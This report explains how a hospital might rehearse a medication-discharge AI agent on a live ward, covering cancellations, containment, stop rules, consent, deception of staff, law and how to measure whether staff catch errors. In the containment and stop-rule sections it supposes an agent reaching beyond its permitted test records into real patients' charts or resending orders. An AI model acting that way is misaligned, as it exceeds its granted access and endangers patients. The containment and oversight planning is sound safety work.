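*National Emergency Department Overcrowding Scale as a Predictor* (Croft, Gerhart and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that rule out a session at a large emergency department in St Louis: a "red" or "black" rating on the hospital's own scale of how stretched the department is, an accreditation visit, a simultaneous mass casualty drill, a serious injury to a first responder on duty, and a severe weather alert. A shortage of nurses or doctors is a relative reason not to hold a session, which leaves room for judgement.

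Cancellations are common. Minors, Yusaf and colleagues (2023) tracked them across 11 New York hospitals that reviewed 13 no-go criteria before every session (*Enhancing Safety of a System-Wide In Situ Simulation Program Using No-Go Considerations*). According to *Inhospital cardiac arrest*, the Danish programme that uncovered the telephone and lift faults cancelled nearly as many sessions as it ran and interrupted six of those it started.

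| Source | Sessions planned | Sessions that did not go ahead | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors and colleagues | 274 | 51 (19%) | No category recorded for 22% of them |
| Truchot and colleagues (Quebec trial) | 26 | 8 (31%) | Four for pandemic restrictions, two for nursing shortages, two because exhausted nurses refused |
| Croft and colleagues | 16 | 6 (38%) | Not broken down |
| *Inhospital cardiac arrest* | 66 | 30 (45%) | 12 for acute patients, eight for the pandemic, seven for lack of capacity, three for other reasons |

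The pandemic raised two of these rates, and the St Louis programme was new. Even so, a hospital that needs ten rehearsals should probably schedule 13 or more.

Crowding may give early warning that a session will be cancelled. In St Louis, the record system calculates a crowding score every 15 minutes from figures such as the number of patients, the number waiting for a ward bed and the longest wait. A score above 100 means overcrowded, and one above 180 means dangerously overcrowded. Eight hours before the start, the score averaged 161 for sessions that organisers later cancelled and 121 for those that went ahead. One or two hours before, the difference was no longer statistically significant. With only 16 sessions, this evidence is only suggestive, but checking the score eight hours ahead takes little effort.

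The department's score averaged 138 over the whole period, so the organisers would have run very few sessions if they had cancelled whenever it passed 100. Thresholds have to suit the place, and a ward that is always short-staffed may need to bring in cover for the rehearsal instead of waiting for a quiet day.

Cancelling sessions also affects what a hospital learns, because those that go ahead tend to fall on calmer days, when staff have more time to notice an agent's mistake.

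### Where one order can go

An agent's order moves through the hospital's systems, unlike a manikin, which stays where the organisers put it. Connections to these systems make a live rehearsal worth doing, but they also let errors spread beyond it. Huo and colleagues point out that testing an agent from start to finish usually requires a deployed or nearly deployed environment, and that it is hard to check every side effect, such as a changed database entry or a call to an outside service.

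Suppose the discharge agent is working on a test patient whom the system lists in bed 12. It orders a blood thinner and a blood test to go with it, then prepares the discharge. The route below is invented, and each hospital would have to trace its own with the people who run these systems.

| Where the order goes | What normally happens next | How it could touch a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | A pharmacist checks the order, and the ward receives a labelled dose | Real orders wait longer, or a nurse gives the dose to whoever is in bed 12 |
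| Laboratory | A label prints, and someone goes to take blood | They take it from a real patient, whose result then goes into the test record |
| Billing | The system creates a charge | Someone whose address or insurance number is on the test record gets a bill |
| Bed board | Bed 12 shows as occupied, then as about to become free | A patient in the emergency department waits for a bed that is empty, or sets off for one that isn't |
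| Patient messaging | Instructions go to the telephone number on the record | A stranger who has that number receives medical advice |
| Outside services | The family doctor and local pharmacy receive copies | The pharmacy prepares the drug, or staff ring a number to ask about a patient who doesn't exist |

Some of these risks have simple fixes. The test patient's bed can be one that no real patient could occupy, such as "SIM 1", and every phone number on the record can belong to the simulation team.

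Injected failures need more thought, because the organisers hope staff will catch them but must plan for what happens if nobody does. For each failure, they should mark on the route the last point at which they can safely stop it. For a wrong dose, that might be when the pharmacist approves the order. A team member in the pharmacy would then end the case and cancel the order before anyone prepares the drug. If the agent has left a blood thinner off the list, the case can safely run until a nurse hands the list to the actor playing the patient.

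The agent might also search by name, find a real person, and write to that person's chart. Rehearsing wrong-patient errors makes this more likely. Telling the agent to work only on test patients isn't enough, because the rehearsal is partly testing whether it follows instructions, so the hospital has to remove the agent's access to all other patients' records.

Other software may react to the test patient too. A separate bed-management agent could read that bed 12 will soon be free and assign it to someone, without anyone in the rehearsal knowing. The organisers should list every automated process that reads the record and exclude the test patient from any they aren't testing.

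### Three settings for the agent

The safest place to rehearse is a copy of the record system, like those hospitals use for testing and training. The agent can order anything there without a dose leaving the pharmacy, as long as the IT department has disconnected the copy from printers, drug cabinets and text messaging. If the copy is up to date, staff see the same screens and menus as usual. But a pharmacist has to log in to a separate system to see the agent's order, so she knows it's a test, and she isn't reviewing it among 30 real ones. A rehearsal in the copy can therefore show whether a mistake is visible on the screen, but not whether a pharmacist would look at it during a busy shift.

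When the rehearsal uses a test patient in the live system, the order joins the pharmacist's real queue, and she may be on the phone when it arrives. But all the routes in the table above are open.

Some hospitals have already put simulated patients into live systems. StatPearls' *Latent Safety Threat Identification via Medical Simulation* (2023) describes trauma simulations in a busy urban emergency department. The simulations used the hospital-wide paging system, formally registered the patient in the electronic record and involved the radiology department. Brazil and colleagues cite listing simulated patients in a hospital's electronic record as one way simulation becomes part of real processes and can disrupt them. The US government's SAFER guides, which help hospitals use electronic records safely, recommend carefully monitoring test patients in live systems and giving them names that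 nobody could mistake for real ones.

A more widespread precedent for fictitious orders is the medication ordering test from the Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that rates hospitals. Hospital staff set up fictitious patients, enter orders that would be dangerous if real, and record which ones trigger a warning. The test is about the advice prescribers get while ordering, so it offers little guidance on what to do once an order reaches other departments. In all of these examples, people enter the orders and can stop when the exercise ends, but an agent may keep entering them.

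The third setting is the live system, but each order or message from the agent is held until someone on the simulation team releases it. Unlike in a silent trial, the order goes through after a short delay, and the agent gets the system's real reply and perhaps a call from the pharmacist.

The person releasing the actions should check only where each one is going. If she also corrects the agent's clinical mistakes, the ward staff will never see them, and the session will test her instead of them. After approving 40 harmless actions she may approve the next without reading it, so software should first reject anything that isn't for a test patient. An agent that gets no reply while its order is held may send the order again, so the organisers need to try out the holding area at a desk.

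Holding writes is the best choice for a first session on the ward, after a trial run in the copy. The hospital can later let the agent write freely to the test patient if several sessions have passed without a misdirected action and the delay seems to be changing how staff behave. For the most dangerous failures, such as a tenfold overdose, it may never be worth giving up the hold.

### Containing the agent and cleaning up

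*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety and security, describes the usual controls, which include giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, limiting what its credentials can access, letting people approve its actions or take over, and keeping logs that reveal tampering. Simulation programmes have their own checklists. *In Situ Simulation Safety Briefing Checklist* (Brazil and Purdy, 2018) calls for a safety lead, an agreed way to abort the session, a plan for the switchboard, and named people to account for imitation drugs and restock equipment. The ward's own leader or a delegate marks the session "go" or "no go" on the British Columbia Simulation Network's *Pre and Post In Situ Simulation Safety Checklist* (2019).

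The list below combines the two traditions. No one has tested it as a whole.

Before the session:

- The agent has its own account, separate from any it uses for real work. The account can open and change only the test records, and it expires the same day.
- Software blocks every message, call or order to a recipient who is not on a written list.
- The test records carry an obviously fictitious name and a warning that also appears on printed labels and in other departments' queues.
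- The pharmacy, laboratory, switchboard and bed managers know when the session starts and whom to ring about it.
- One named person watches the agent, can halt it, and has no other job during the session.
- That person has halted the agent the same day, partway through a task, and confirmed that nothing more went out.

After the session:

- The team closes the agent's account and cancels any order, appointment or message still waiting.
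- Someone compares the agent's log with what each system received.
- Someone counts the imitation drugs, labels and borrowed equipment against a list made beforehand.
- Everyone who heard that the session was starting hears that it is over.
- Someone checks all the systems again the next morning.

The warning on the test record makes the rehearsal less realistic, because a pharmacist who reads "TEST" may check the order more carefully than usual, or not at all. The hospital could hide the warning from participants only, but a participant might then pass an unmarked order to a colleague outside the exercise. It is better to keep the warning and accept that the measured catch rate may be slightly inaccurate. The consent process should cover what patients and staff are told about the session in advance.

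A halt needs testing because it may do less than people expect. Switching off the model might leave orders in a queue or another program resending a failed message. A halt also can't recall a text message or a porter already on the way, so the person in charge of it needs both the switch and the telephone numbers of every department on the route.

Raemer and colleagues compare counting supplies before and after a session to counting surgical instruments. A team can count an agent's actions in the same way. If the log shows 14 writes but the hospital's systems received 15, the team has to find the extra one. It should search first for everything attached to the test patient, then for everything the agent's account did. The second search matters more because the first would miss a write to a real patient's chart.

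It makes sense to do this before the debrief, or to give the job to someone who isn't attending, because stray drugs are most dangerous in the minutes after a session and stray orders may be too. The check the next morning is for slower processes, such as a billing program that may run overnight. A reminder about a fictitious appointment may go out days later, so any booking for the test patient needs another check after its date has passed.

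### Stop rules for an invented ward

A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, that cancels or ends a rehearsal. The rules below are for an imaginary 28-bed medical ward rehearsing its discharge agent at 2 p.m. on a weekday, with the agent's writes held for release. The thresholds are all illustrative, and a real ward would have to set its own with the nurses, pharmacists and IT staff who would deal with the consequences.

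| When | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | The emergency department's crowding score is above 180 | The organisers cancel |
| 6 a.m. | The record system has had an outage or an upgrade in the past 24 hours | The organisers cancel |
| 1 p.m. | The ward is short of two or more nurses, or of one with no cover | The organisers postpone |
| 1 p.m. | Three or more patients need observations at least every hour | The organisers postpone |
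| 1 p.m. | More than 20 real orders are waiting for the ward's pharmacist | The organisers wait 30 minutes, then postpone |
| 1 p.m. | A patient has died unexpectedly on the ward in the past 48 hours | The organisers cancel |
| 1:30 p.m. | In the halt test, the agent takes more than 10 seconds to stop, or any action goes out afterwards | The organisers cancel |
| During the session | The agent tries to open, change or contact anything outside the test list, even if software blocks it | The operator halts the agent, and the session ends |
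| During the session | A real emergency call comes from the ward | The session ends, and staff leave at once |
| During the session | An urgent real order has waited more than 10 minutes because of the rehearsal | The session ends |
| During the session | More than five of the agent's actions are waiting for release | The operator pauses the agent until she has cleared them |
| During the session | Someone outside the exercise starts acting on a test order | The safety lead rings them, and the session ends |
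| 30 minutes after the end | A write, label or drug is still unaccounted for | The team files an incident report and warns the departments concerned |

The 6 a.m. check uses the eight-hour interval from St Louis, although nobody has shown that emergency department crowding predicts trouble on a medical ward. The check is included because a discharge rehearsal occupies the people who free up the beds that a crowded emergency department needs.

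If the rules for cancelling a session are written in advance, a junior nurse doesn't have to argue with a professor who has already brought in a manikin and a film crew. The rules can't cover everything, so the nurse in charge should also be able to cancel for any reason. Whoever cancels should write down why. If the ward cancels four sessions in a row because the pharmacist is overloaded, the hospital has learned that the person it was counting on to catch the agent's mistakes may be too busy to do so.

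When the software blocks an attempt to open a real patient's chart, the hospital should report the attempt as it would a near miss in ordinary care. It should also keep the agent off the ward until someone has explained the attempt, even if the team is tempted to restart the agent because no one was harmed. The report should include a searchable word such as "simulation", because incident systems may have no category for such events, as the Gold Coast service found with its own.

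## Consent, disclosure and ethical review

Software can keep an agent's orders from reaching real patients during a rehearsal, but the organisers still have to decide what to tell the people affected. A pharmacist may approve a wrong order in front of her colleagues, a patient in the next bed may overhear the discussion, and the mistake may have come from a former patient's chart. These people face different risks, and some of them can't realistically refuse.

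### Staff who take part

Clinicians who take part risk stress, embarrassment and feeling that they are being assessed. In interviews by Truchot and colleagues during the Quebec trial of announced and unannounced sessions, some people worried about being judged by peers, though a senior nurse thought the sessions would make people more open about their mistakes. Sessions also burden the coworkers who have to fill in. A healthcare assistant said these coworkers get annoyed when someone leaves for a simulation just after four new trauma patients arrive.

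Staff should know beforehand what the sessions are for, whether anyone will record them, who will see the results and how to decline. The *Healthcare Simulationist Code of Ethics*, an international code for people who run simulations, also calls for organisers to disclose when an activity is research.

Whether staff can refuse depends on the format. In a Quebec hospital department, volunteers signed up for announced sessions, while the department's usual alert called people on shift to unannounced ones. Some nurses still refused. One said that colleagues left when they saw a manikin, to protest against their workload. They thought the training was a management project, but the doctors, residents and nurses who organised it had no connection with the hospital's management.

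A pharmacist reviewing orders may deal with the agent's order before she has thought about whether she wants to take part, so the organisers need to ask her in advance. She should be able to give her refusal to someone other than her manager. If she declines, the hospital should arrange cover for the whole period when the rehearsal could happen, because replacing her for a single afternoon would reveal the date.

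Voluntary participation may make the results look better than they should. As a Quebec nurse pointed out, the people who sign up are the ones who are interested. They may also be the ones who check an agent's work most carefully.

Actors also need protection. In *Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma*, Meng, Fei and colleagues (2026) warn that clinics could confuse data from an actor's visit with the actor's own medical records. The test record should therefore contain none of the actor's real details.

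### Patients nearby, in the data and in the first live use

During a rehearsal, patients in nearby beds may wait longer for an answer to the call bell, and some may be frightened by what they overhear. A woman who hears a nurse say that a blood thinner is missing from a discharge list may reasonably wonder whether the list is hers. A sign and a brief explanation from the nurse can deal with most of this. Both should tell patients that staff are practising with an invented patient, that nobody's treatment is changing, and whom to ask about it.

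Bystander patients can't meaningfully refuse an exercise that goes on around them. Those who object can ask to move, but not if they are asleep or delirious. Consent therefore can't justify putting bystanders at risk, and the organisers have to keep the risk low by other means, such as stop rules. Filming is easier to refuse, since the organisers can point the camera elsewhere or leave it off.

The agent should see no real charts during the rehearsal. Real patients' data is used earlier, during the silent trial and when organisers turn an error from that trial into a scenario. The organisers should rebuild the case with a different age, history and dates, and keep only the details that led to the error. If they change only the name on the chart, a nurse may still recognise the 74-year-old with heart failure whose daughter couldn't come until Thursday.

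If an agent reads every chart on the ward, the hospital can rarely ask every patient to consent to a silent trial. It can still publish what the agent reads, whether the vendor receives any of that data, and how patients can opt out, if they can. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) name patient engagement as something silent trials could address but often don't.

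Patients in the first live use face the most risk, because the agent's mistakes can injure them directly. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, argue that a standard consent form is often not enough at this stage. They propose a "Transparency Statement" that explains the AI's role in the patient's care, how well it performed in validation and how it is known to fail. A hospital testing a discharge agent might use the statement to tell patients that software prepares the medication list, a doctor and a pharmacist check it, and the software sometimes left a drug out in tests.

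Patients can refuse some uses of an agent. For example, a nurse can phone a patient who doesn't want its messages. But an agent that manages beds has to take account of every bed, so one patient can hardly opt out. Even when patients can refuse, the choice isn't very free if refusing means three more hours in hospital on the day of discharge. The hospital can rehearse a refusal by having an actor playing a patient say that she doesn't want software to prepare her list. Observers would then see whether anyone on the ward still knows how to prepare the list without it.

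### Whether organisers may mislead staff

Weller and colleagues report that New Zealand's NetworkZ courses have a rule against provoking errors or misleading participants, along with a strong emphasis on psychological safety. An injected failure would break that rule. The programme has trained more than 3,350 staff in about 265 courses, so hospitals can find threats without misleading anyone. But the researchers did not compare the rule with an alternative, so their study doesn't show that misleading staff does harm.

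The New York cardiac arrest programme hid only when a session would happen, whereas the closest precedent for an injected failure falsified what happened in the session. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) told 38 doctors in a simulation suite at Imperial College London that an AI tool had passed several tests on past data. In fact, the researchers had invented all of its recommendations, some of them dangerous. The first recommendation each doctor saw was always safe, to establish some trust in the tool.

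The doctors gave written consent to the study, and the researchers told them at the end that the advice was invented, so that it would not affect their view of real AI tools. The college's research governance team and the UK's Health Research Authority approved the experiment. But the doctors knew they were in a simulation and had no real patients waiting, so the approval is only a partial precedent for rehearsals on a working ward.

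The main reason for not warning staff is that people who expect an error look for it. A pharmacist who knows that the 3 p.m. discharge list contains a mistake will compare it with the old list line by line, which she might not do with the other 30 lists. Researchers who send actors into clinics as unannounced standardised patients make a similar argument. *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* reports that two ethics committees waived clinicians' consent, partly because asking for it would have threatened the study's validity and might have exposed the actors. The committees also judged that clinicians faced no more than minimal risk. *Tuberculosis care quality in urban Nigeria* describes a similar waiver.

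This argument applies to only some of what a rehearsal might test. Surprise made practically no difference to the number of threats per session in Quebec, and an inbox that nobody watches at weekends stays unwatched even if everyone knows about the exercise. Secrecy matters mainly when the hospital wants to measure the catch rate (the share of the agent's errors that staff stop or escalate), because that rate depends on how carefully people look.

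One argument against deceiving staff is that it can cause harm after the exercise. Staff who learn that the simulation team plants wrong orders may take the next suspicious order for another test and respond more slowly to a real error. Staff may also feel humiliated, because the organisers choose injected failures that some people are likely to miss, and those people will miss them in front of colleagues.

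Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, defend some deception but say it can leave people feeling tricked or angry, for example when a member of the simulation team poses as a colleague and draws up the wrong drug so that participants have to challenge the mistake. Clinicians may also feel betrayed when they discover that a patient was an actor, even if they consented months earlier, perhaps in an employment contract. The article is a debate piece based largely on their own experience, so it doesn't show how common these reactions are.

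Staff also have some reason to fear being appraised. Evans and colleagues found that researchers mainly used unannounced sessions to audit a system or measure clinical performance against a benchmark. A promise that nobody is judging individuals will seem insincere if the hospital later circulates a table of who missed what.

Calhoun, Pian-Smith and colleagues note in *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Deception in Simulation* that some simulation specialists consider deception essential while others question whether it is necessary. The *Healthcare Simulationist Code of Ethics* permits deception if organisers keep it to a minimum and don't use it to conceal risk or an intent to harm or punish.

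A hospital should probably begin without deception. If the live agent handles routine work on a test patient and staff know about the exercise, the session fully satisfies the New Zealand rule. Replaying a mistake the agent actually made is less deceptive than having a hidden person type its messages, because the organisers can truthfully say afterwards that the agent makes this mistake. Any further deception should need a specific reason, such as measuring how often staff catch a dangerous error.

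### Ways to mislead staff less

One compromise is to ask staff to consent to an unannounced session at some point within a set period, but this does not remove the stress. *Design of simulation-based medical education* (Sørensen, Østergaard and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which about a third of staff found unannounced sessions stressful and unpleasant, although all of them knew that some would take place within a specific period. A shorter period might help, because staff would spend less time wondering whether each order is a test.

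Giving staff no warning at all may be worse than giving them some notice. The Quebec staff did not know that unannounced sessions were possible, and four of the nine planned unannounced sessions were cancelled, compared with four of the 17 announced ones. The pandemic and staff shortages explain much of this, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of notice alone. An earlier trial by Freund and colleagues found no significant difference in self-reported stress between unannounced sessions and sessions with an hour's notice. But Truchot and colleagues point out that both kinds took place on the same day, so staff could guess that another session was coming.

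Organisers can also disclose the general subject of a session but withhold the details. In the study by Meng and colleagues, clinicians agreed to take part in research on communication with marginalised patients, but the researchers did not mention that they were measuring stigma around HIV and sexual orientation. A hospital could similarly tell staff that a session is about working with the discharge agent, without naming the error.

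The notice should also warn staff that some of the agent's output will be wrong. This may make them more careful than usual, but they should get the same warning when the agent goes live. If they do, a rehearsal with the warning is closer to real use than one without it. Frequent errors may distort behaviour more than the warning does. A third of the recommendations in the Imperial College experiment were unsafe, and staff who see that many errors will soon expect them, whatever they have been told.

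A notice that combines these measures might read:

> Between 3 and 21 May, the simulation team will run up to four sessions on this ward with the discharge agent and an invented patient. Some of the agent's work will be wrong, as it sometimes will be after launch. We may have caused these mistakes ourselves, and one of us may write some of the agent's messages. We are testing the agent and the ward's checks. Your manager will not see how any individual did. You can decline by ringing the simulation office, and you do not have to give a reason.

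The notice leaves out the day, the patient's name and the error. Agency staff won't have seen the email, so the nurse in charge would have to go through the notice with them at the start of a shift.

Every rehearsal needs a full debrief, but a debrief can't replace consent, because it happens after people have taken part. Alinier and Oriot think organisers can keep technical tricks secret, such as how a manikin produces a pulse, but should use the debrief to discuss any error staged by someone posing as a colleague and explain the reason for it. After a rehearsal, the organisers should say which of the agent's outputs were false and whether a person wrote any of them. Everyone who handled the order needs to hear this, including a pharmacist in another building. Otherwise someone may leave believing that she nearly killed a patient, or that the agent makes a mistake it has never made. If the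 session was research, participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know the truth.

### Quality improvement, service evaluation or research

The same session can count as quality improvement, service evaluation or research, depending mainly on its purpose. Quality improvement aims to make a particular ward work better, while service evaluation judges how well a service is working. US regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and British policy makes a similar distinction. Research usually requires independent ethical review and a formal decision about each participant's consent. Hospital managers may be able to approve the other two themselves.

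In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) tested software for reading chest X-rays in seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. They ran it silently, so clinicians saw none of its output. It read 13,802 X-rays from family doctors' referrals in June and July 2024. The team registered the project as a service evaluation and did not need formal ethical approval. They anonymised the data before analysis. They did not involve patients in the design, on the grounds that the software could not affect patients' care.

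That reasoning doesn't apply to a rehearsal, where the hospital wants to study how staff react. The Manchester radiologists couldn't react to output they never saw. Calling the session a service evaluation would be reasonable if the ward only wanted to find out whether its checks work. If the organisers warned a random half of the staff and compared how often each group caught the failures, to learn how clinicians in general respond, they would be doing research.

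Some projects combine training or quality improvement with research. The New Zealand courses were training, but Weller and colleagues obtained ethical approval to study what happened to the threats, with written consent from the hospitals and the people they interviewed. A hospital could run a rehearsal as quality improvement and seek separate approval for research interviews held afterwards. It should request that approval before the first session, while people can still consent in advance.

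In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews the ethics of research on people. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, propose matching the review to how close an AI system is to affecting anyone:

- In stage 1, developers train the system on existing data, and the board looks mainly at the data and the study's design.
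- In stage 2, people may review the system's output, but it can't influence real decisions or enter official records. The board formally decides whether a clinical system is a medical device.
- In stage 3, the system influences real decisions. The board looks for ways to override it, continued monitoring and a plan for switching it off. If the study involves deception, a debrief is mandatory.

Longo and colleagues write that stage 2 studies typically qualify for expedited review, while stage 3 studies need full board review. They describe stage 2 as running the system silently on live clinical data, whereas Eto and colleagues generally expect stage 2 testing to take place separately from live patient data and the record system.

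A rehearsal doesn't fit clearly into either stage. If the safeguards work, the agent can't affect a real patient's treatment, which suggests stage 2. But it may write to a live record system, and staff act on what it produces. Eto and colleagues report that more than 21 institutions have adopted or adapted their framework, so the board reviewing a rehearsal may well use it. The organisers should tell the board what the agent can access and what staff will believe during the rehearsal, and let it choose the level of review.

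A hospital should ask someone independent of the project to review any planned deception, even if the session is officially quality improvement, because a pharmacist who learns she was deceived will feel the same whatever the session is called. A small panel with a staff representative and a member of the ethics committee could do the review.

### The law on testing

The main American rules on consent are in the Common Rule, which covers federally supported research on people. It applies to a rehearsal only if the session is research, in which case the staff are the human subjects. One exemption that could suit rehearsals well covers brief, harmless behavioural studies of adults who have agreed to take part. It allows deception if participants have agreed beforehand that the researchers may mislead them about the study's nature or purpose. It does not apply if the researchers have reason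 to think participants will find the experience offensive or embarrassing, which could rule out some injected failures.

If no exemption applies, an IRB can waive or alter consent under these conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk, which roughly means the risks of daily life or a routine examination.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- Any use of identifiable information is necessary in practice.
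- The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

A rehearsal might fail to meet the second condition, because if staff can consent weeks ahead to an unannounced session, it is hard to argue that consent is impracticable. Whether it meets the first condition depends partly on record-keeping, because a file that names the nurse who missed a fatal dose could threaten her job.

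The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for studies of unapproved medical devices, which can include software, though some administrative software is exempt because it is not a medical device. These rules define a subject as someone on whom investigators use the device, someone whose specimen they use it on, or a control, so an invented patient is not a subject. A first live use that tests whether an unapproved agent is safe could fall under the rules, and the FDA itself must approve any study that poses a significant risk. Since January 2024, IRBs have been able to waive consent in minimal-risk device studies too, but a study of an agent that orders drugs for real patients is unlikely to qualify.

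Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act cover testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions. The provider submits a plan to the national authority for approval, registers the test and normally finishes within six months. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Participants give informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

The EU AI Act defines testing in real-world conditions as taking place outside a laboratory or "otherwise simulated environment". A rehearsal with an invented patient is arguably simulated, though a lawyer could reply that the ward, the staff and the record system are real. If the rehearsal did count as real-world testing, Article 61 would require participants' informed consent. The organisers would then find it hard to conceal an injected failure, because the Act's definition of informed consent requires them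 to tell participants everything relevant to their decision to take part.

These provisions are changing. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the original Article 60 was open to systems that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk because of their purpose. Software for triaging emergency patients is on that list, but many discharge agents would not be. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including testing requirements*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* says they should make real-world testing possible for products in Section B of Annex I. Medical devices are in Section A, so a hospital whose agent counts as a device needs to check the text of the amended Article 60. If it tests the agent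 on real patients, it also has to consider the medical-device rules on clinical investigations.

The amendments also delayed the main duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter from those duties, so hospitals may have to comply with them sooner. A note on Mondaq describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make medical-device law the main regime for medical devices that contain AI.

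England's clinical safety standards for health software are DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Under DCB0160, a hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, keeps a log of hazards and writes a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable. The standards cover risk management and do not require consent. The Manchester team used its silent trial to help prepare a DCB0160 safety case, and a rehearsal could also contribute evidence to one. A hospital should start the safety work before connecting an agent to its live record system, even if the rehearsal uses an invented patient, because a fault could still affect a real one.

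A rehearsal that uses only invented patients falls outside most of the rules on testing devices on patients. If it also counts as quality improvement, it may fall outside the rules on research. Staff would then have to rely on employment law, data protection law and whatever the hospital has promised them.

### Recordings, logs and discipline

Organisers should ask for consent to filming separately, so that a nurse can take part without being filmed. In Europe and Britain, a recording of an identifiable employee is personal data, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent when their employer is asking. The hospital therefore needs another legal basis for keeping the recording, as well as a deletion date. Once two people have coded the video, the simulation team may have little reason to keep it.

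Removing names doesn't make staff anonymous on a small ward, where everyone knows who "the night pharmacist on 12 May" is. In a similar case, Meng and colleagues reported stigma only for groups, but a data breach could still have linked individual clinicians to bad behaviour and damaged their jobs or reputations. They recommend explaining this risk when asking for consent. A hospital can also combine several sessions before reporting a catch rate, and tell managers about the system's faults without naming the staff who missed them.

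Agent rehearsals also leave evidence that ordinary simulations don't. If a pharmacist approves the wrong order in the live record system, the system's log may show her name, the time and how many seconds she spent on the screen. The simulation team can delete its video but probably not the log. The organisers should find out beforehand who can read the log, including the vendor, and mark the entries as part of a simulation.

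Before the first session, the hospital should promise in writing that nobody will use recordings, notes or log entries from a rehearsal in appraisal, pay or discipline. The personnel department and any staff union should agree to the promise. *Psychological safety in health professions education* notes that statements about confidentiality can reduce participants' anxiety, though they will only do so while managers keep to them.

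The promise can't be absolute, because a nurse might arrive drunk or an observer might see someone put a real patient in danger. The *Healthcare Simulationist Code of Ethics* expects organisers to report unsafe or unethical behaviour. The exceptions should therefore be narrow, and should never include missing an error that the organisers planted. The notice to staff should define them and name the person who decides whether one applies.

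## Running the session and measuring whether staff catch the failure

Once staff have had their notice and the agent can reach only a test patient, the hospital can run the rehearsal. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exercise but reports no actual drills. An organisation would quietly put mistakes into the AI advice its staff receive, see who follows the advice, step in before it does harm, and debrief people afterwards. In one example, doctors check AI-drafted emails to patients. The organisation would warn people who follow bad advice and might later send them on a course. A hospital that has promised not to judge individuals should instead measure how well the ward's checks work.

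### A running order

In the invented 28-bed ward used earlier, an actor plays a 74-year-old woman who is ready to go home. The injected failure is a replayed medication list that leaves out her blood thinner. The session needs a facilitator, a safety lead, an operator who releases the agent's actions and can halt it, and two observers, one on the ward and one in the pharmacy.

| Time | What happens | What the team records |
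|---|---|---|
| 1:45 p.m. | The nurse in charge confirms that the session can go ahead | Staffing, and how many real orders are waiting in the pharmacy |
| 2:00 | The agent starts on the test patient and does some routine work correctly | Whether staff accept, change or reject the correct work |
| 2:12 | The operator releases the list without the blood thinner | The moment of failure |
| 2:12 to 2:45 | The doctor, pharmacist and nurse deal with the list among their other tasks | When each of them opens it, what they check and whom they ring |
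| When someone corrects the list, or the nurse hands it to the actor | The operator halts the agent, and staff finish the discharge by hand | How long this takes, and what staff can't find |
| 2:55 | The safety lead tells every department that the session is over, and a colleague starts checking the logs | Any action still unaccounted for |
| 3:00 to 3:20 | Participants answer three questions in writing, then debrief together | Their answers, and any latent safety threats |

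Before an announced session, the facilitator can spend five minutes explaining who is playing the patient, which telephone numbers to use and what phrase stops the session. If the session is unannounced, most of this briefing has to be in the notice that staff received weeks earlier. In both cases, staff should already have had the training they would get before the agent's launch. Otherwise the session mostly tests how well they cope with unfamiliar software.

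The case should continue for a few minutes after someone spots the missing drug, so observers can see whether anyone checks the rest of the agent's work, tells the doctor who signed the list, or stops the agent from producing the same list again.

The three written questions come from an established method of measuring situation awareness, which asks people what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Kang, Rossetti and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Designing and testing clinical simulations of an early warning system* to test CONCERN, software that predicts from nurses' charting which patients will deteriorate. Their sessions had a five-minute introduction, a 30-minute scenario and a ten-minute debrief. Seventeen nurses took part, 12 of them in one group. When the simulated patient's rating changed from green to yellow while her vital signs stayed normal, nurses in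 most sessions said they would check her more often and contact the doctor.

Kang and colleagues asked their questions after each half of the scenario. In a rehearsal, a question halfway through could alert staff to the error, so the facilitator should wait until the end. The questions should still come before any discussion, because people who have already heard about the error may wrongly remember having suspected it. Each participant writes down what they thought the agent had done, who they believed had checked it, and what they expected to happen to the patient.

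### What to count

The hospital should define each measure before the first session, when nobody has a result to defend.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Caught or not | Whether someone stopped the error, or passed it to a person who could, before it reached the actor. These are separate entries |
| Time to catch | Minutes since the operator released the error, and minutes since the person who caught it first opened the list |
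| Who caught it | The person's role, and whether the hospital was relying on that role as a check |
| Workaround | Any way staff got round the agent, such as copying the old list |
| Extra work | Staff minutes spent on this discharge, compared with an ordinary one |
| Recovery by hand | Whether staff could finish without the agent, and how long they took |
| Correct work rejected | The share of the agent's correct outputs that staff discarded or redid |

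The last measure is essential because a ward that rejected everything the agent produced would have a perfect catch rate. Extra work matters because it can discourage people from catching errors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as suspicious. The specialist has to document and justify overruling the tool.

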